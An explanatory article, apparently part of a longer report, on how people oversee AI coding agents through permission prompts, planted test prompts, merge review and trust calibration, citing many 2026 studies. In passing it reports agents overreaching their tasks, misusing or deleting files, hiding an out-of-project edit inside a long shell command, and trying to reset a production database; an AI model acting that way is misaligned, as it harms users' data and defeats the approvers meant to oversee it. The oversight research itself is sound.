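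Auto mode blocks actions itself, while Yan's model flagged them and left the decision to a person. If the model had blocked all ten actions it flagged, it would have stopped all seven overreaches, along with three actions the user needed. Yan's result suggests that a team can lose the benefit of an accurate reviewer by letting a hurried person overrule it. It is not evidence that people detect more than an automated reviewer does.

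### Repetition and rarity

People pay less attention to a prompt when they see it repeatedly. This effect, called habituation, was a problem long before AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research on security prompts. That research found that few users paid attention to or understood the permission screens that appear when installing an app, and that people accepted consent forms without much thought when the forms resembled familiar boilerplate. It also found that a warning's design greatly affected whether it worked.

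People who rarely need to intervene can also lose track of what a system is doing. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) calls this a loss of situation awareness. A developer who hasn't followed any of the agent's last 40 steps may read the next approval prompt carefully and still not know whether the command makes sense.

The evidence for habituation at merge review is suggestive. Yu and colleagues found that inline comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review as approvals rose. The same projects' approval rate for code written by people fell over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. But Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality, and fewer comments would be reasonable if the agents had improved.

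People are more likely to miss a target when it is rare, even if they are searching for it. Radiologists look for three or four cancers in every 1,000 women screened, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. In an artificial baggage-screening task that *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites, cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that screeners also decide more quickly that nothing is there when targets are rare.

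*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were no worse at telling a target from a harmless item, but they required more evidence before reporting one. They therefore missed more targets and usually raised fewer false alarms. The paper found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. The size of the effect is less certain, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects.

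By analogy, a developer who has approved 500 harmless commands may still know what a dangerous one looks like but need stronger evidence before refusing it. The analogy isn't exact, because the prompt displays the command and the developer doesn't have to search for it. Caruso and colleagues also found a stronger effect when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Approvers seldom get such feedback, so laboratory results may overstate the effect for them, although a developer does learn something each time a command runs and nothing breaks.

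Cutting harmless prompts should help with both problems, because the developer sees fewer prompts and a larger share of them need to be refused. But Yan's filtered prompts show that this may not be enough.

### What prompts leave out

Even an attentive approver can't act on a danger that the approval prompt doesn't show. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 described demonstrated attacks, and the other 83 described weaknesses.

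Problems with human review were a cause in 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had let actions run without a prompt, and in 31, the prompt contained too little information; some reports fit both groups. Most of these failures are therefore not evidence of whether people read prompts, because no prompt appeared. The reports also can't be used to calculate how often approvers catch dangerous actions, since people rarely post about commands they refused.

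The uninformative prompts showed a command but not its effect on files. One request to run a Python setup script looked routine, but approving it allowed any code in the script to run. In another example, Codex wrapped a simple text replacement in a long chain of shell commands, which a user would have had to decode to see that it changed a file outside the project. The user could also choose not to be asked about such edits again.

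Hossain and colleagues tested how much additional information in an approval prompt improves people's decisions. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file named "report.csv", which contains the raw invoices. The recipient and file name look fine, and only the file's history reveals the problem.

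Eighty volunteers judged 12 requests each, half of them bad, using one of four types of prompt:

| What the prompt contained | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
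| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Organising them around the consequence may have helped further, but after adjustment the plausible effects range from 20 percentage points fewer bad approvals to 4 points more. When the danger depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 bad requests with each of the two fullest prompts.

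The most detailed prompts took at least twice as long to judge and led to more false alarms. With the consequence prompt, people refused 14% of good requests. If only one request in 1,000 were bad, people refusing at that rate would turn down about 140 good requests for each bad one submitted. They would probably become less suspicious if bad requests were that rare, and might then catch a smaller share of them.

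Zhong and colleagues propose letting the user judge a command's effects after it has run. Their system, YoloFS, holds an agent's file changes in a temporary layer until the user accepts them. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, the changes stayed on hold for the user to reject. YoloFS prompts the user before an agent reads a protected file, because nobody can undo the read once the agent has seen a secret. It covers only files on the user's machine, so it couldn't have prevented the PocketOS deletion.

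### How to plant harmless test cases

Airport security already tests its screeners during normal work. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, describe Threat Image Projection, a system that many countries require. It adds a picture of a weapon or explosive to the X-ray of a traveller's bag and reveals that the picture was a test when the screener spots it. Screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take further training.

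The shop could test its permission prompts in a similar way:

1. The team writes test prompts for each kind of action that the gate is meant to stop, such as a reset aimed at the production database. It also writes harmless look-alikes, such as a reset of the throwaway test database, to measure false alarms.
2. The tool shows a test prompt between two real ones. Nothing runs whichever button the developer clicks, and the agent's real request waits for its own decision.
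3. The team tells developers that tests will happen but not when, and promises to use the results to judge the gate and not to rank people.
4. Software chooses the moments at random and records how many prompts the developer has already answered that day.
5. The tool reveals each test straight after the answer, and the developer can note what they did or didn't notice.
6. The team gives the automated reviewer the same test prompts and fills in a two-by-two table like Anthropic's.

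The shop could use the table to see whether its own developers catch anything the automated reviewer misses. Anthropic's testers caught hardly anything it missed, but people who know the shop's systems might catch more.

Suppose the shop has ten developers who each see 40 prompts a day, and that one prompt in 200 is a dangerous test. That gives two tests a day, or 100 in ten working weeks. If the developers refuse 30 of the 100, the estimated catch rate, c, is 30%. With n tests, the margin of error at 95% confidence is roughly:

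1.96 × √(c × (1 − c) / n) = 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100) = 9 percentage points

The true catch rate is then probably between 21% and 39%. In the earlier dollar example, the gate needed a catch rate of at least 19% to pay for itself after including the cost of false alarms, so it appears worthwhile.

But the formula treats the 100 answers as independent, and ten answers from the same developer tend to be similar. If the correlation between one person's answers is 0.1, the 100 tests give only as much information as about 53 independent ones (100 / (1 + 9 × 0.1)). The range widens to between 18% and 42%, and the team can no longer be sure that the gate is worthwhile. Testing more developers would narrow the range more than testing the same ten again.

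Comparing two designs takes more tests. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new prompt raises the catch rate from 30% to 50%, the shop would need about 93 independent tests of each version. Results for individual developers are nearly useless at this scale, because someone who refuses three of ten test commands could have a true catch rate anywhere from 7% to 65%.

### How planted cases can mislead

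Testing approvers changes their behaviour. If one real request in 1,000 is dangerous, adding one test per 200 prompts makes dangerous-looking requests about six times as common. In experiments with students searching for letters on a screen, Becker and colleagues found that planted targets improved detection mainly by making targets seem more frequent. The shop's measured catch rate may therefore be higher than the rate before testing began, and the improvement may fade if the tests stop.

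The improvement may also be limited to the kinds of action tested most often. In one of Becker and colleagues' experiments, planting targets raised detection of the more frequently planted type from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the less frequently planted type rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be due to chance. If the shop tests only database resets, its developers may get better at spotting resets but not at noticing a command that sends customers' phone numbers to an outside server. Varying the tests and basing them on the team's own near misses would reduce this risk.

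If a test command is unrelated to the current task, developers may recognise it as a test, and the measured catch rate will be too high. They may also start to assume that every strange command is a test and refuse a real one without reporting it. Telling developers immediately when a command was a test prevents this, because they then know that a strange command with no such message is real.

Tests can also make people refuse too often. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reviews seven methods for improving searches for rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and they also raised false alarms. Becker and colleagues saw no rise in false alarms with planted targets. The shop can check for this problem by comparing how often developers refuse the harmless look-alikes in the first and last weeks of testing.

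For a few very serious approvals, a second approver may be a better use of time than planted tests. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image. But Becker and colleagues report that studies disagree about whether a second searcher reduces misses of rare targets. Paying two approvers may also be too expensive for routine work, so the shop could reserve the second approver for the few migrations it runs on live data.

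## Reviewing agent-written code before it is merged

A merge reviewer has more information than someone answering a permission prompt, because the agent has finished, the whole change is visible, and automated tests have usually run. The reviewer has to make sure that the change does what the developer asked, that it breaks nothing else, and that the team can maintain it.

Tests can settle part of this by running the code on examples and comparing the results with what someone expected. The shop's tests can show that the account page saves a phone number and that customers can still place orders, but they can't show that the expectations were right. If the agent misread the request and made the phone number compulsory, it may also write a test to check that the page rejects an empty box, and that test will pass. Tests also miss cases nobody thought of, such as a customer seeing someone else's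 number by changing the web address.

They reveal even less about maintenance. A reviewer has to judge whether the next developer will understand the code, and whether the agent wrote a second phone number checker because it didn't find the first. Such judgments are a large part of code review. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research which found that most changes resulting from review improve things like structure and documentation, and only a minority fix what the code does.

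*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) treats the correctness of a change and its reviewability as separate properties. A failing test can make a faulty change easy to review, but reviewers will struggle with a correct change if they can't check any of the evidence for it.

### What reviewers want before they approve

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries for *Plausible Is Not Enough*. Each answered matched questions about pull requests written by people and pull requests written mainly by AI. About half had reviewed more than 40 AI-written pull requests. Before reading the code in detail, 64.9% trusted an AI-written pull request less than a human-written one, 24.3% trusted both equally, and 10.9% trusted the AI-written one more.

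The survey also asked what most often convinces reviewers that they have checked enough, what they do if they can't verify part of a change in time, and what makes them stop and ask for more information:

| Reviewer's answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Approves after reasoning through all the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Approves because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
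| If unsure, blocks the change until someone resolves the doubt | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| If unsure, asks for specific evidence | 44.7% | 28.7% |
| If unsure, approves and records the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Stops because it's unclear who owns the change | 14.6% | 29.3% |

More respondents ran or inspected tests when the code was AI-written (65.0%, compared with 52.1%), but fewer accepted tests as sufficient. This is reasonable if the agent also wrote the tests. A reviewer can learn something from running them but may still want to work out independently, for example, what happens when a customer leaves the phone number blank.

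For human-written changes, 77.9% of respondents considered the author's track record. For AI-written changes, 57.5% considered the expertise of the person who had prompted the AI, and only 32.3% considered the tool's reputation. But the person who prompted the AI is an imperfect substitute for an author. The share of respondents who would ask for clarification about difficult logic was 70.9% for human-written changes and 50.0% for AI-written ones, and one respondent complained that AI-generated code leaves "no author intent to appeal to".

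When a change was AI-written, reviewers were about twice as likely to want a statement that someone could explain and maintain it, but their interest in a named owner hardly changed. The developer at the shop could therefore add a short note to the agent's pull request on which parts they checked themselves, how they checked them, and what they are still unsure about.

Rahman and colleagues relied on people's own accounts of what they do, and one question invited complaints by asking what made AI-written changes harder to approve. The survey can't show whether the lower trust is deserved, because it didn't compare anyone's answers with the quality of the code they review. A reviewer who blocks every doubtful AI-written change will also delay good code.

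Experimental results are less consistent. In one experiment cited by Rahman and colleagues, Singh and colleagues told 385 developers that a proposed revision came from either a person or an AI. The stated source had no detectable effect on whether developers accepted the revision, but they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

### How people read code they believe an AI wrote

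Khojah and colleagues used an eye tracker to compare what reviewers say with what they do. They asked 32 practitioners from 20 organisations to review four Python files of about 77 lines each. Labels attributed some passages to an invented AI tool and showed the prompt it had supposedly received. People had actually written all the code before ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot came out. Each passage carried the label for some participants and not for others, so the label accounts for any consistent difference in how the two groups read it.

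Participants looked longer at labelled code. They spent about five seconds more on a six-line passage that normally took about 15 seconds, and 15 seconds more (60%) on a 25-line passage. There was hardly any difference for very short passages.

The label had no measurable effect on how far participants' eyes jumped between resting points. Short jumps suggest line-by-line reading, and long ones suggest skimming. Many participants said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly, but by this measure they had only spent longer on it. Twenty of the 32 said they treated all the code alike, but they also tended to give the labelled passages some extra attention.

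The length of eye movements measures care only indirectly, and the additional seconds may have gone into useful thinking. An earlier study that Khojah and colleagues cite found that people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files but didn't score whether participants found them. Their experiment is good evidence that reviewers describe their own reading inaccurately, but it can't show whether the label helped them find the faults.

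Many companies tell staff to take special care with AI-generated code. Khojah and colleagues argue that such policies should specify what careful review involves, because the participants in their study were improvising. Fourteen participants used the prompt in their review, and some compared it with the code repeatedly to check whether the tool had done what was asked. The shop could make this a standard step by attaching the developer's original request to every agent's pull request. It could also give reviewers concrete tasks, such as trying to open another customer's account page.

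### What the records on GitHub show

Public repositories record when a pull request was opened and merged and who commented on it. *On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) used these records to compare pull requests within the same popular projects, separating changes that an agent submitted through its own account from those that a person submitted after working with an agent. The table shows only merged pull requests. Its last two rows cover people who had no earlier code in the project.

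| Submitted by | Comments | Reviews | No feedback from another person | Average time to merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent's account | 3.25 | 3.21 | 2% | 2.4 days |
| A person working with an agent | 0.18 | 0.15 | 87% | 4 hours |
| A person working without an agent | 2.99 | 5.52 | 23% | 3.7 days |

Changes that people made with an agent were merged about 20 times faster than those they made alone, usually without comment from anyone else. But changes from agents' own accounts got nearly as much attention as human ones, so AI authorship alone can't explain the light review. Others may assume that a person who submits an agent's code has already read it. Some of the people who worked with agents may also have been new team members with permission to merge their own work.

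*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) followed 2,860 projects until February 2026. The share of merged agent pull requests that had received no human review fell from more than half in mid-2025 to about 12% by February 2026, slightly below the rate of about 14% for human-written ones. The median time to merge rose from roughly 20 minutes to between two and three hours for agent pull requests, and from about five hours to eight for human-written ones.

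In 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person in the discussion was the one who had submitted the change, compared with 21.5% for human-written ones. That person is an independent reviewer if the agent counts as the author, but is approving their own work if the agent counts as a tool. Agarwal and colleagues show that independent review looks more common for agents' code under the first interpretation and much less common under the second. GitHub takes the stricter view by requiring a second reviewer for Copilot's pull requests.

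Studies also differ on how much discussion agents' pull requests receive. Agarwal and colleagues found that 50.2% of agents' pull requests received no review comments, compared with 37.9% of people's. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found more comments on agents' work than on people's, and a study of 278,790 review conversations, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), found 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. These findings could all be true if many of the agents' pull requests get no discussion and the rest need more than usual.

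More agent pull requests now get a human reviewer, but the repeat reviewers Yu and colleagues followed commented less over time. A project can send every change to a reviewer while each reviewer looks less closely.

### Easy changes or shallow review?

Fast merging with few comments may mean that agents get simple jobs, such as correcting documentation, that need little discussion. Gao and colleagues suspect this but didn't analyse what kinds of task the changes involved. Fast merging may also mean that reviewers approve plausible-looking code without examining it.

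Some evidence supports the first explanation. Among projects that merged some changes unreviewed, Agarwal and colleagues found that people skipped review for 69% of agents' changes to tests, 41% of their reorganisations of existing code, and 25% of their bug fixes. For human-written changes, the rates varied much less, from 8% to 14%. These projects seem to have chosen which agent changes to read. Skipping review of tests is questionable, though, because a faulty test can make later changes look safe.

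The decline in comments that Yu and colleagues found fits the second explanation better, because the median size of the changes stayed the same. However, a change can become easier without becoming shorter.

Time to merge is a poor measure of how carefully people review code. The same reviewers took 3.5 times as long to respond by the end, even though they commented less, probably because they took longer to get to each pull request.

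Three other kinds of data would separate the explanations better:

| What to measure | If the changes are easy | If the review is shallow |
|---|---|---|
| Later fixes, compared with human changes of similar type and difficulty | No more common | More common |
| Catch rate when someone knows which changes are faulty | As high as for human changes | Lower |
| Time with the code actually open, for changes of equal difficulty | About the same | Shorter |

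*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) compares how often agents' and people's merged changes need a follow-up fix. It also cites an analysis by Rahman and Shihab, who found that developers modify agents' code less often than people's, but that more of those modifications correct faults than adapt the code to new needs. These findings don't show whether agents' or people's code needs more fixes. For example, if developers made 100 modifications to human code, 40 of them fixes, and 60 to the same amount of agent code, 36 of them fixes, the agent code would have needed fewer fixes. With 80 modifications, 48 of them fixes, it would have needed more.

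Counts of later fixes also miss faults that nobody has noticed yet, and faults may go unnoticed for longer in code that nobody read. Experiments avoid this problem because researchers know in advance which changes are wrong. *Information Needs in Code Review* (2026) proposes an experiment in which reviewers see either the code alone, a full record of the agent's steps, or evidence extracted from that record. The experiment will mainly measure how often reviewers approve incorrect changes, and will also check whether their confidence matches the correctness of their decisions.

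### When changes arrive faster than people can review them

Even careful reviewers may start to skim if too many changes are waiting. Suppose the shop has grown, and its reviewers can together handle 32 changes in an eight-hour day, or one every 15 minutes. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from submission to decision, in working days, is:

1 / (changes the team can review per day − changes that arrive per day)

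| Changes arriving per day | Share of capacity used | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 63% | 40 minutes |
| 25 | 78% | 69 minutes |
| 30 | 94% | 4 hours |
| 31 | 97% | 8 hours |

In every row, reading a change takes 15 minutes on average, and the rest of the time is spent waiting. When 20 changes arrive each day, the team has enough spare time to catch up after a busy morning. When 30 arrive, the team has almost no spare time, so a backlog can last for days. At 32 or more, the queue keeps growing.

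The formula assumes that changes arrive at random moments but at a steady average rate, and that review times vary randomly, with many short reviews and a few long ones. It also assumes that the team works like a single reviewer who takes changes in order of arrival and reviews each one only once. If four reviewers worked in parallel and each took an hour per change, the average would be about 73 minutes for 20 arrivals and four and a half hours for 30. Real delays are often longer because reviewers have other duties and rejected changes come back for another review.

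*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) estimates how many more pull requests engineers merge when they use agents. It covers tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft, which gave staff access to Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. From January 5 to April 29, 2026, early adopters merged an estimated 24.0% more pull requests than they would have without the tools (95% range 14.5% to 33.7%), based on the records of engineers who never used either one. The gain was 29.4% in February and 20.0% in March and April, but the difference could be due to chance.

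If the shop's 25 daily changes rose by 24% to 31, the average time to a decision would go from 69 minutes to a full working day. Microsoft's engineers evidently managed to merge the additional work, but Murphy-Hill and colleagues didn't measure how much time they spent reviewing it or whether the software got better or worse. Agents may also free up some time for reviewing. One senior developer told the researchers about giving an agent a task and then reviewing other people's pull requests while it worked.

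Reviewers can also clear the queue by reading less. If the shop's reviewers spent ten minutes per change instead of 15, they could handle 48 a day, and with 30 arrivals a day the average time would fall from four hours to 27 minutes. A manager who tracked only merge times would see a large improvement even if the catch rate had halved.

### Ways to reduce the load

Smaller changes are easier to understand. Studies cited in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) found that agents' larger pull requests were less likely to be merged, and one found this for every agent it examined. Larger changes may involve harder tasks, so splitting one wouldn't necessarily make its parts as safe as a change that was small from the start. Small changes of similar size would still make the queue more predictable. If every review took exactly 15 minutes, the average time with 30 arrivals would be just over two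 hours instead of four. The agent shouldn't split a change so finely that nobody sees how the parts interact. The shop's reviewer, for example, needs to know that the migration and the account page treat an empty phone number the same way.

**Sorting by risk** lets low-risk changes merge after automated checks alone. If ten of the shop's 30 daily changes skipped human review, the other 20 would get a decision in 40 minutes on average, provided they were no harder to review than the ten that skipped it. In practice, the team would exempt the easy ones. If those took only five minutes each to review, the remaining 20 would need an average of 20 minutes each, and a decision would take about two hours, which is still half the original delay. Practitioners whose writing Agarwal and colleagues analysed also said that requiring human approval for every change slows review down and that limiting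 it to important changes speeds it up.

**A second model** can review a change and find some faults before a person opens it. If this cut the shop's average human review from 15 minutes to 12, the time to get through review with 30 arrivals would fall from four hours to 48 minutes. Practitioners disagree about how much these models catch. One article in the collection that Agarwal and colleagues studied reports that CodeRabbit, a commercial AI reviewer, found about 82% of planted bugs. Another argues that automated review catches style problems but misses those that appear only when many customers use the system at once.

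The model also needs evidence beyond the agent's own account of its work. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* classes the agent's summary, and even the test output it reports, as testimony, because a reviewer who reads only these can't tell whether they are true. A model that runs the phone number page itself can check the work independently, but one that reads only the agent's summary may repeat the agent's mistake. The human reviewer may then take the two matching accounts as confirmation.

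With **stronger tests and specifications**, people do some of their work before the agent starts. The shop's developer could specify that the phone number is optional and that only its owner can see it, then have someone other than the agent write tests for both requirements. Those tests would catch the two faults described earlier without anyone reading the code. But the developer has to anticipate each requirement, and the tests won't reveal that the agent has duplicated an existing function.

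### Merging without human reading

Some teams have gone further and made human review optional or banned it. *Harness engineering* (2026), by Lopopolo, an engineer at OpenAI, describes a product for which Codex wrote every line, including the tests. People may review the changes but don't have to. In five months, a team of three engineers merged about 1,500 pull requests, an average of 3.5 per engineer per day, and built up roughly a million lines of code. The team has since grown to seven.

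A million lines over 1,500 pull requests is about 670 lines per request, so each engineer would have to read roughly 2,300 lines a day to review everything. The team relies on other checks instead. Codex reviews its own changes and has other agents review them until all approve. It starts a separate copy of the application for each change, reproduces the bug, and tests the fix. Automated rules block code that breaks the intended structure. People still set priorities, write acceptance criteria, and judge the results.

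Lopopolo defends having few merge gates on the grounds that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive", but adds that having so few would be irresponsible for a team with low output. The argument also depends on faults showing up soon and doing little damage, which is more likely for an internal test product than for the shop's customer records. Agents may not correct the faults by themselves either. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, later work left most failed tests unrepaired.

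Skipping review also created clean-up work. Codex copied poor patterns already in the code, and the team used to spend every Friday fixing them. Manual clean-up couldn't keep up, so agents now scan for deviations and submit small fixes, most of which a person can review in under a minute. Lopopolo estimates that building the product took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand, but he reports no defect rate and says the team doesn't know how well such a codebase will stay coherent over years.

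According to Tessl, which interviewed Lopopolo, the team came to trust the quality of the code out of necessity, when a third engineer joined and there were more pull requests than the team could review. By this account, the team relied more on the agents' work because its own workload had grown, before it had much evidence about the quality of the code.

StrongDM, which makes security software, has a stricter rule that "Code must not be reviewed by humans" (McCarthy, 2026, *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*). Agents work from specifications and scenarios describing what users should be able to do. StrongDM reserves human effort for stating what the software should do and correcting the system as a whole. According to *Software Factory paradigm*, a set of notes on the method, the team stores the scenarios outside the codebase so that agents can't write code merely to pass them. It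 measures how often the software's behaviour satisfies the scenarios, and it built imitations of outside services such as Slack to test without limit.

Hidden scenarios are a good check when an agent writes both the code and its tests. They are weaker against faults that nobody imagined, which include many security faults. At the shop, a scenario in which customers edit their own phone numbers would pass even if they could also see everyone else's numbers.

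In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, Willison asks how banning review could be sensible when language models are prone to "inhuman mistakes". Tests may miss these mistakes too, because people tend to write tests for the mistakes that people make. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that the approach upsets how responsibility for software is assigned and that existing regulation isn't ready for it. A commentary on OpenAI's post, *Harness Engineering*, argues that automated checks should direct human effort to where it matters most, not necessarily eliminate it.

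A team that stops reviewing changes also loses understanding of its code. Many practitioners in the collection studied by Agarwal and colleagues say that a team learns its own code by reading changes. If nobody has read the account page, the person called in when it fails must learn the code from scratch, or ask an agent and hope that its explanation is right. But a reviewer who skims 670 lines doesn't learn much either, so a team loses less by dropping cursory reviews than by dropping careful ones.

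A team could estimate how often the changes it merged unread contain serious faults by having someone carefully read a random sample of them. If that person finds no serious fault in 60 changes, the true rate is probably below 5%. An online shop might accept that rate for the layout of its account page, but it would be far too high for migrations that run on live customer data.

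## How trust in an agent grows with use

A team that stops reading some of its agent's changes because there are too many, as Lopopolo's did, relies on the agent more but doesn't necessarily trust it more. But trust tends to grow as people use a system, and psychologists studied how this happens in aircraft, ships and factories long before coding agents existed.

### Relying on automation too much or too little

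In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley named four main ways people deal with automation. Use is voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, which can lead people to miss its failures. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. Abuse is automating work without due regard for how it affects the people who have to work with the result.

At the shop, merging faulty migrations without reading them is misuse, and rewriting sound code by hand is disuse. If a manager tells the developer to run six agents at once and personally approve every command, that is abuse, because nobody could do both well. Parasuraman and Riley warn that abuse can lead to misuse and disuse.

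False alarms are a common reason people stop using an automated system. They often occur because the designers didn't consider how rare the real danger is. Suppose an automated reviewer flags one in 20 of the agent's acceptable actions, and one action in 1,000 is dangerous. The developer gets about 50 false alarms for every real danger and may soon switch the reviewer off, even if it catches every dangerous action.

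### What trust rests on

According to Lee and See, people base their trust in automation on three kinds of information: its performance (what it does, including its past record), its process (how it works), and its purpose (why its designers built it). At the shop, the developer may trust the agent with migrations because the last 30 ran without errors (performance), because the agent tries each migration on a throwaway database before submitting it (process), or because its maker advertises it for database work (purpose).

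Trust that depends on only one of these is easily lost. If the developer knows only that the last 30 migrations worked, one corrupted table may destroy their confidence in all of them. A developer who also knows that the throwaway database is empty can see that the test would miss problems with existing customer records, and can check for those in future.

People often have to decide whether to trust a new tool before they have any experience with it. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, operators read a description of a system's purpose and trusted it highly from the start. A developer who has just read an agent's product page may also start out with high trust in the agent.

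Trust also has to fit the system. Lee and See distinguish three aspects of this fit:

- **Calibration** is how closely trust matches the system's capability overall.
- **Resolution** is how well differences in trust reflect differences in capability. If one agent gets 95% of changes right and another 60%, a developer who expects 85% and 80% has poor resolution.
- **Specificity** is whether trust applies to particular functions and moments. A developer might trust the agent's page layouts but not its migrations, or trust it less late in a long session.

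Trust can be well calibrated on average and still have poor specificity. Suppose the agent gets 95% of page layouts and 65% of migrations right, and does equal numbers of each. A developer who expects 80% of each to be right is correct on average, but will probably check the layouts too much and the migrations too little.

Trust and reliance also affect each other. People usually have to rely on a system to see how it performs, so those who distrust an agent rarely find out whether it works well. But people monitor a highly trusted system less often, and Lee and See point out that trust may therefore keep growing even when faults occur. For example, a developer who skims the agent's changes finds fewer faults, concludes that the agent is doing well, and skims more.

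Reliance can also change while trust stays the same. In studies that Lee and See review, people tended to choose automatic control when they trusted the system and lacked confidence in themselves, and manual control when the reverse was true. A developer who knows little about databases may accept the agent's migrations but rewrite its web pages, even while trusting both equally. Workload also affects reliance. People whose only task was to monitor automation detected almost all its failures, but people with several tasks, including experienced pilots, missed more.

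### A model that updates trust after each task

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, turned some of these findings into a model that predicts a person's trust from an agent's successes and failures. It represents trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a Beta distribution, a curve whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. Predicted trust is the mean of that curve:

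trust = α / (α + β)

The model adds a weight, s, to α after each success and a weight, f, to β after each failure. The starting values of α and β represent the person's initial trust and how firmly they hold it. For most people in Guo and Yang's data, f was larger than s, so a failure moved trust more than a success did.

The table uses weights from one of their illustrations, s = 20 and f = 50, for a developer at the shop who starts with α = 60 and β = 40.

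| Point in the run | α | β | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| After one good migration | 80 | 40 | 67% |
| After four good migrations | 140 | 40 | 78% |
| After a faulty one | 140 | 90 | 61% |
| After nine more good ones | 320 | 90 | 78% |

If an agent completes four good migrations and then a faulty one, it loses nearly all the trust it gained from the four and needs nine more good migrations to regain it. If the fault comes after 40 good migrations, trust falls only from 95.6% to 90.5%, but the agent needs 54 more good migrations to restore it fully.

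If an agent's reliability, r, stays constant, trust settles at:

r × s / (r × s + (1 − r) × f)

A developer's trust in an agent that is right 90% of the time ends up at 78%. If trust is the share of tasks the developer expects to go well, the developer underestimates the agent.

That result assumes that the developer notices every failure. If they notice only one in five and count the others as successes, the agent appears to be right 98% of the time, and trust settles at 95%, above the actual success rate of 90%. If they noticed about 43% of the failures, trust would settle at 90%, but only because the failures they missed offset the extra weight they gave to those they saw. A developer who then became more careful would trust the agent too little.

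Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who supervised four simulated drones for 100 trials. The model adjusted its weights to each person using their first ten trust ratings and one rating every ten trials after that. Its typical error was about 7 percentage points, compared with 10 and 14 for two earlier models. It fit poorly for some people whose trust swung far more than it predicted, and for four people who almost always reported very low trust.

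The model also assumes that the agent's ability stays the same and that the person learns at once whether each task succeeded. Both assumptions often fail for coding agents, because companies replace their models every few months and a fault in a migration may not appear for weeks. Suppose the shop's agent completes 100 tasks at 80% reliability, and the developer's trust reaches 61%. A new version with 99% reliability then replaces it. After 100 more tasks, the model predicts trust of only 77%, because the old failures still count in full. Trust in the new version alone would eventually settle at 98%.

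### Early failures, recent failures and recovery

In Guo and Yang's model, one failure followed by four successes produces the same trust as four successes followed by one failure. Experiments suggest that the order matters, at least for people who know the subject.

In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020), people with background knowledge who saw a system's errors first started with low trust and mostly kept it, with only 8 of 27 describing even a slight increase later. Knowledgeable people who saw correct results first were less likely to give up on the system when it made mistakes. The order made no such difference for people without background knowledge. Lee and See also describe earlier research in which trust was more resilient when reliability started high and fell than when reliability started low and rose.

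Developers know their subject, so their first few tasks with an agent may have a lasting effect on how much they trust it. If the shop's agent begins with a month of easy page edits, the developer may still trust it too much when it moves on to migrations. A developer who tried a poor agent two years ago may trust a good one too little today. But *Enhancing Trust in LLM-Based AI Automation Agents* (2023) summarises an experiment by Tolmeijer and colleagues in which trust recovered from wrong first results once the system began giving correct ones.

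In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) measured how an automated aid's individual mistakes affect people's trust in it. They asked 75 people to recognise pictures they had seen earlier, with advice from an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. After each of 40 attempts, participants learned whether their final answer was right and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. Correct advice raised trust by an average of 1.2 to 1.9 points, while wrong advice lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0.

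By the end, average trust was 57 in the 70% group, 74 in the 80% group and 82 in the 90% group, though nobody had told the participants how reliable their aid was. This is encouraging evidence that trust can follow quality, but the participants got clear feedback within seconds of every decision, which merge reviewers rarely get.

The result also affected how people judged a mistake. When participants had first chosen the right picture and the aid then gave wrong advice, their trust fell by 5.0 points if their final answer was wrong but only 3.7 if it was right, though the aid had made the same mistake in both cases. The shop's developer might similarly forgive an attempt to reset the production database because the database tool refused to run it, even though the attempt is as good a reason to trust the agent less as a successful reset would be.

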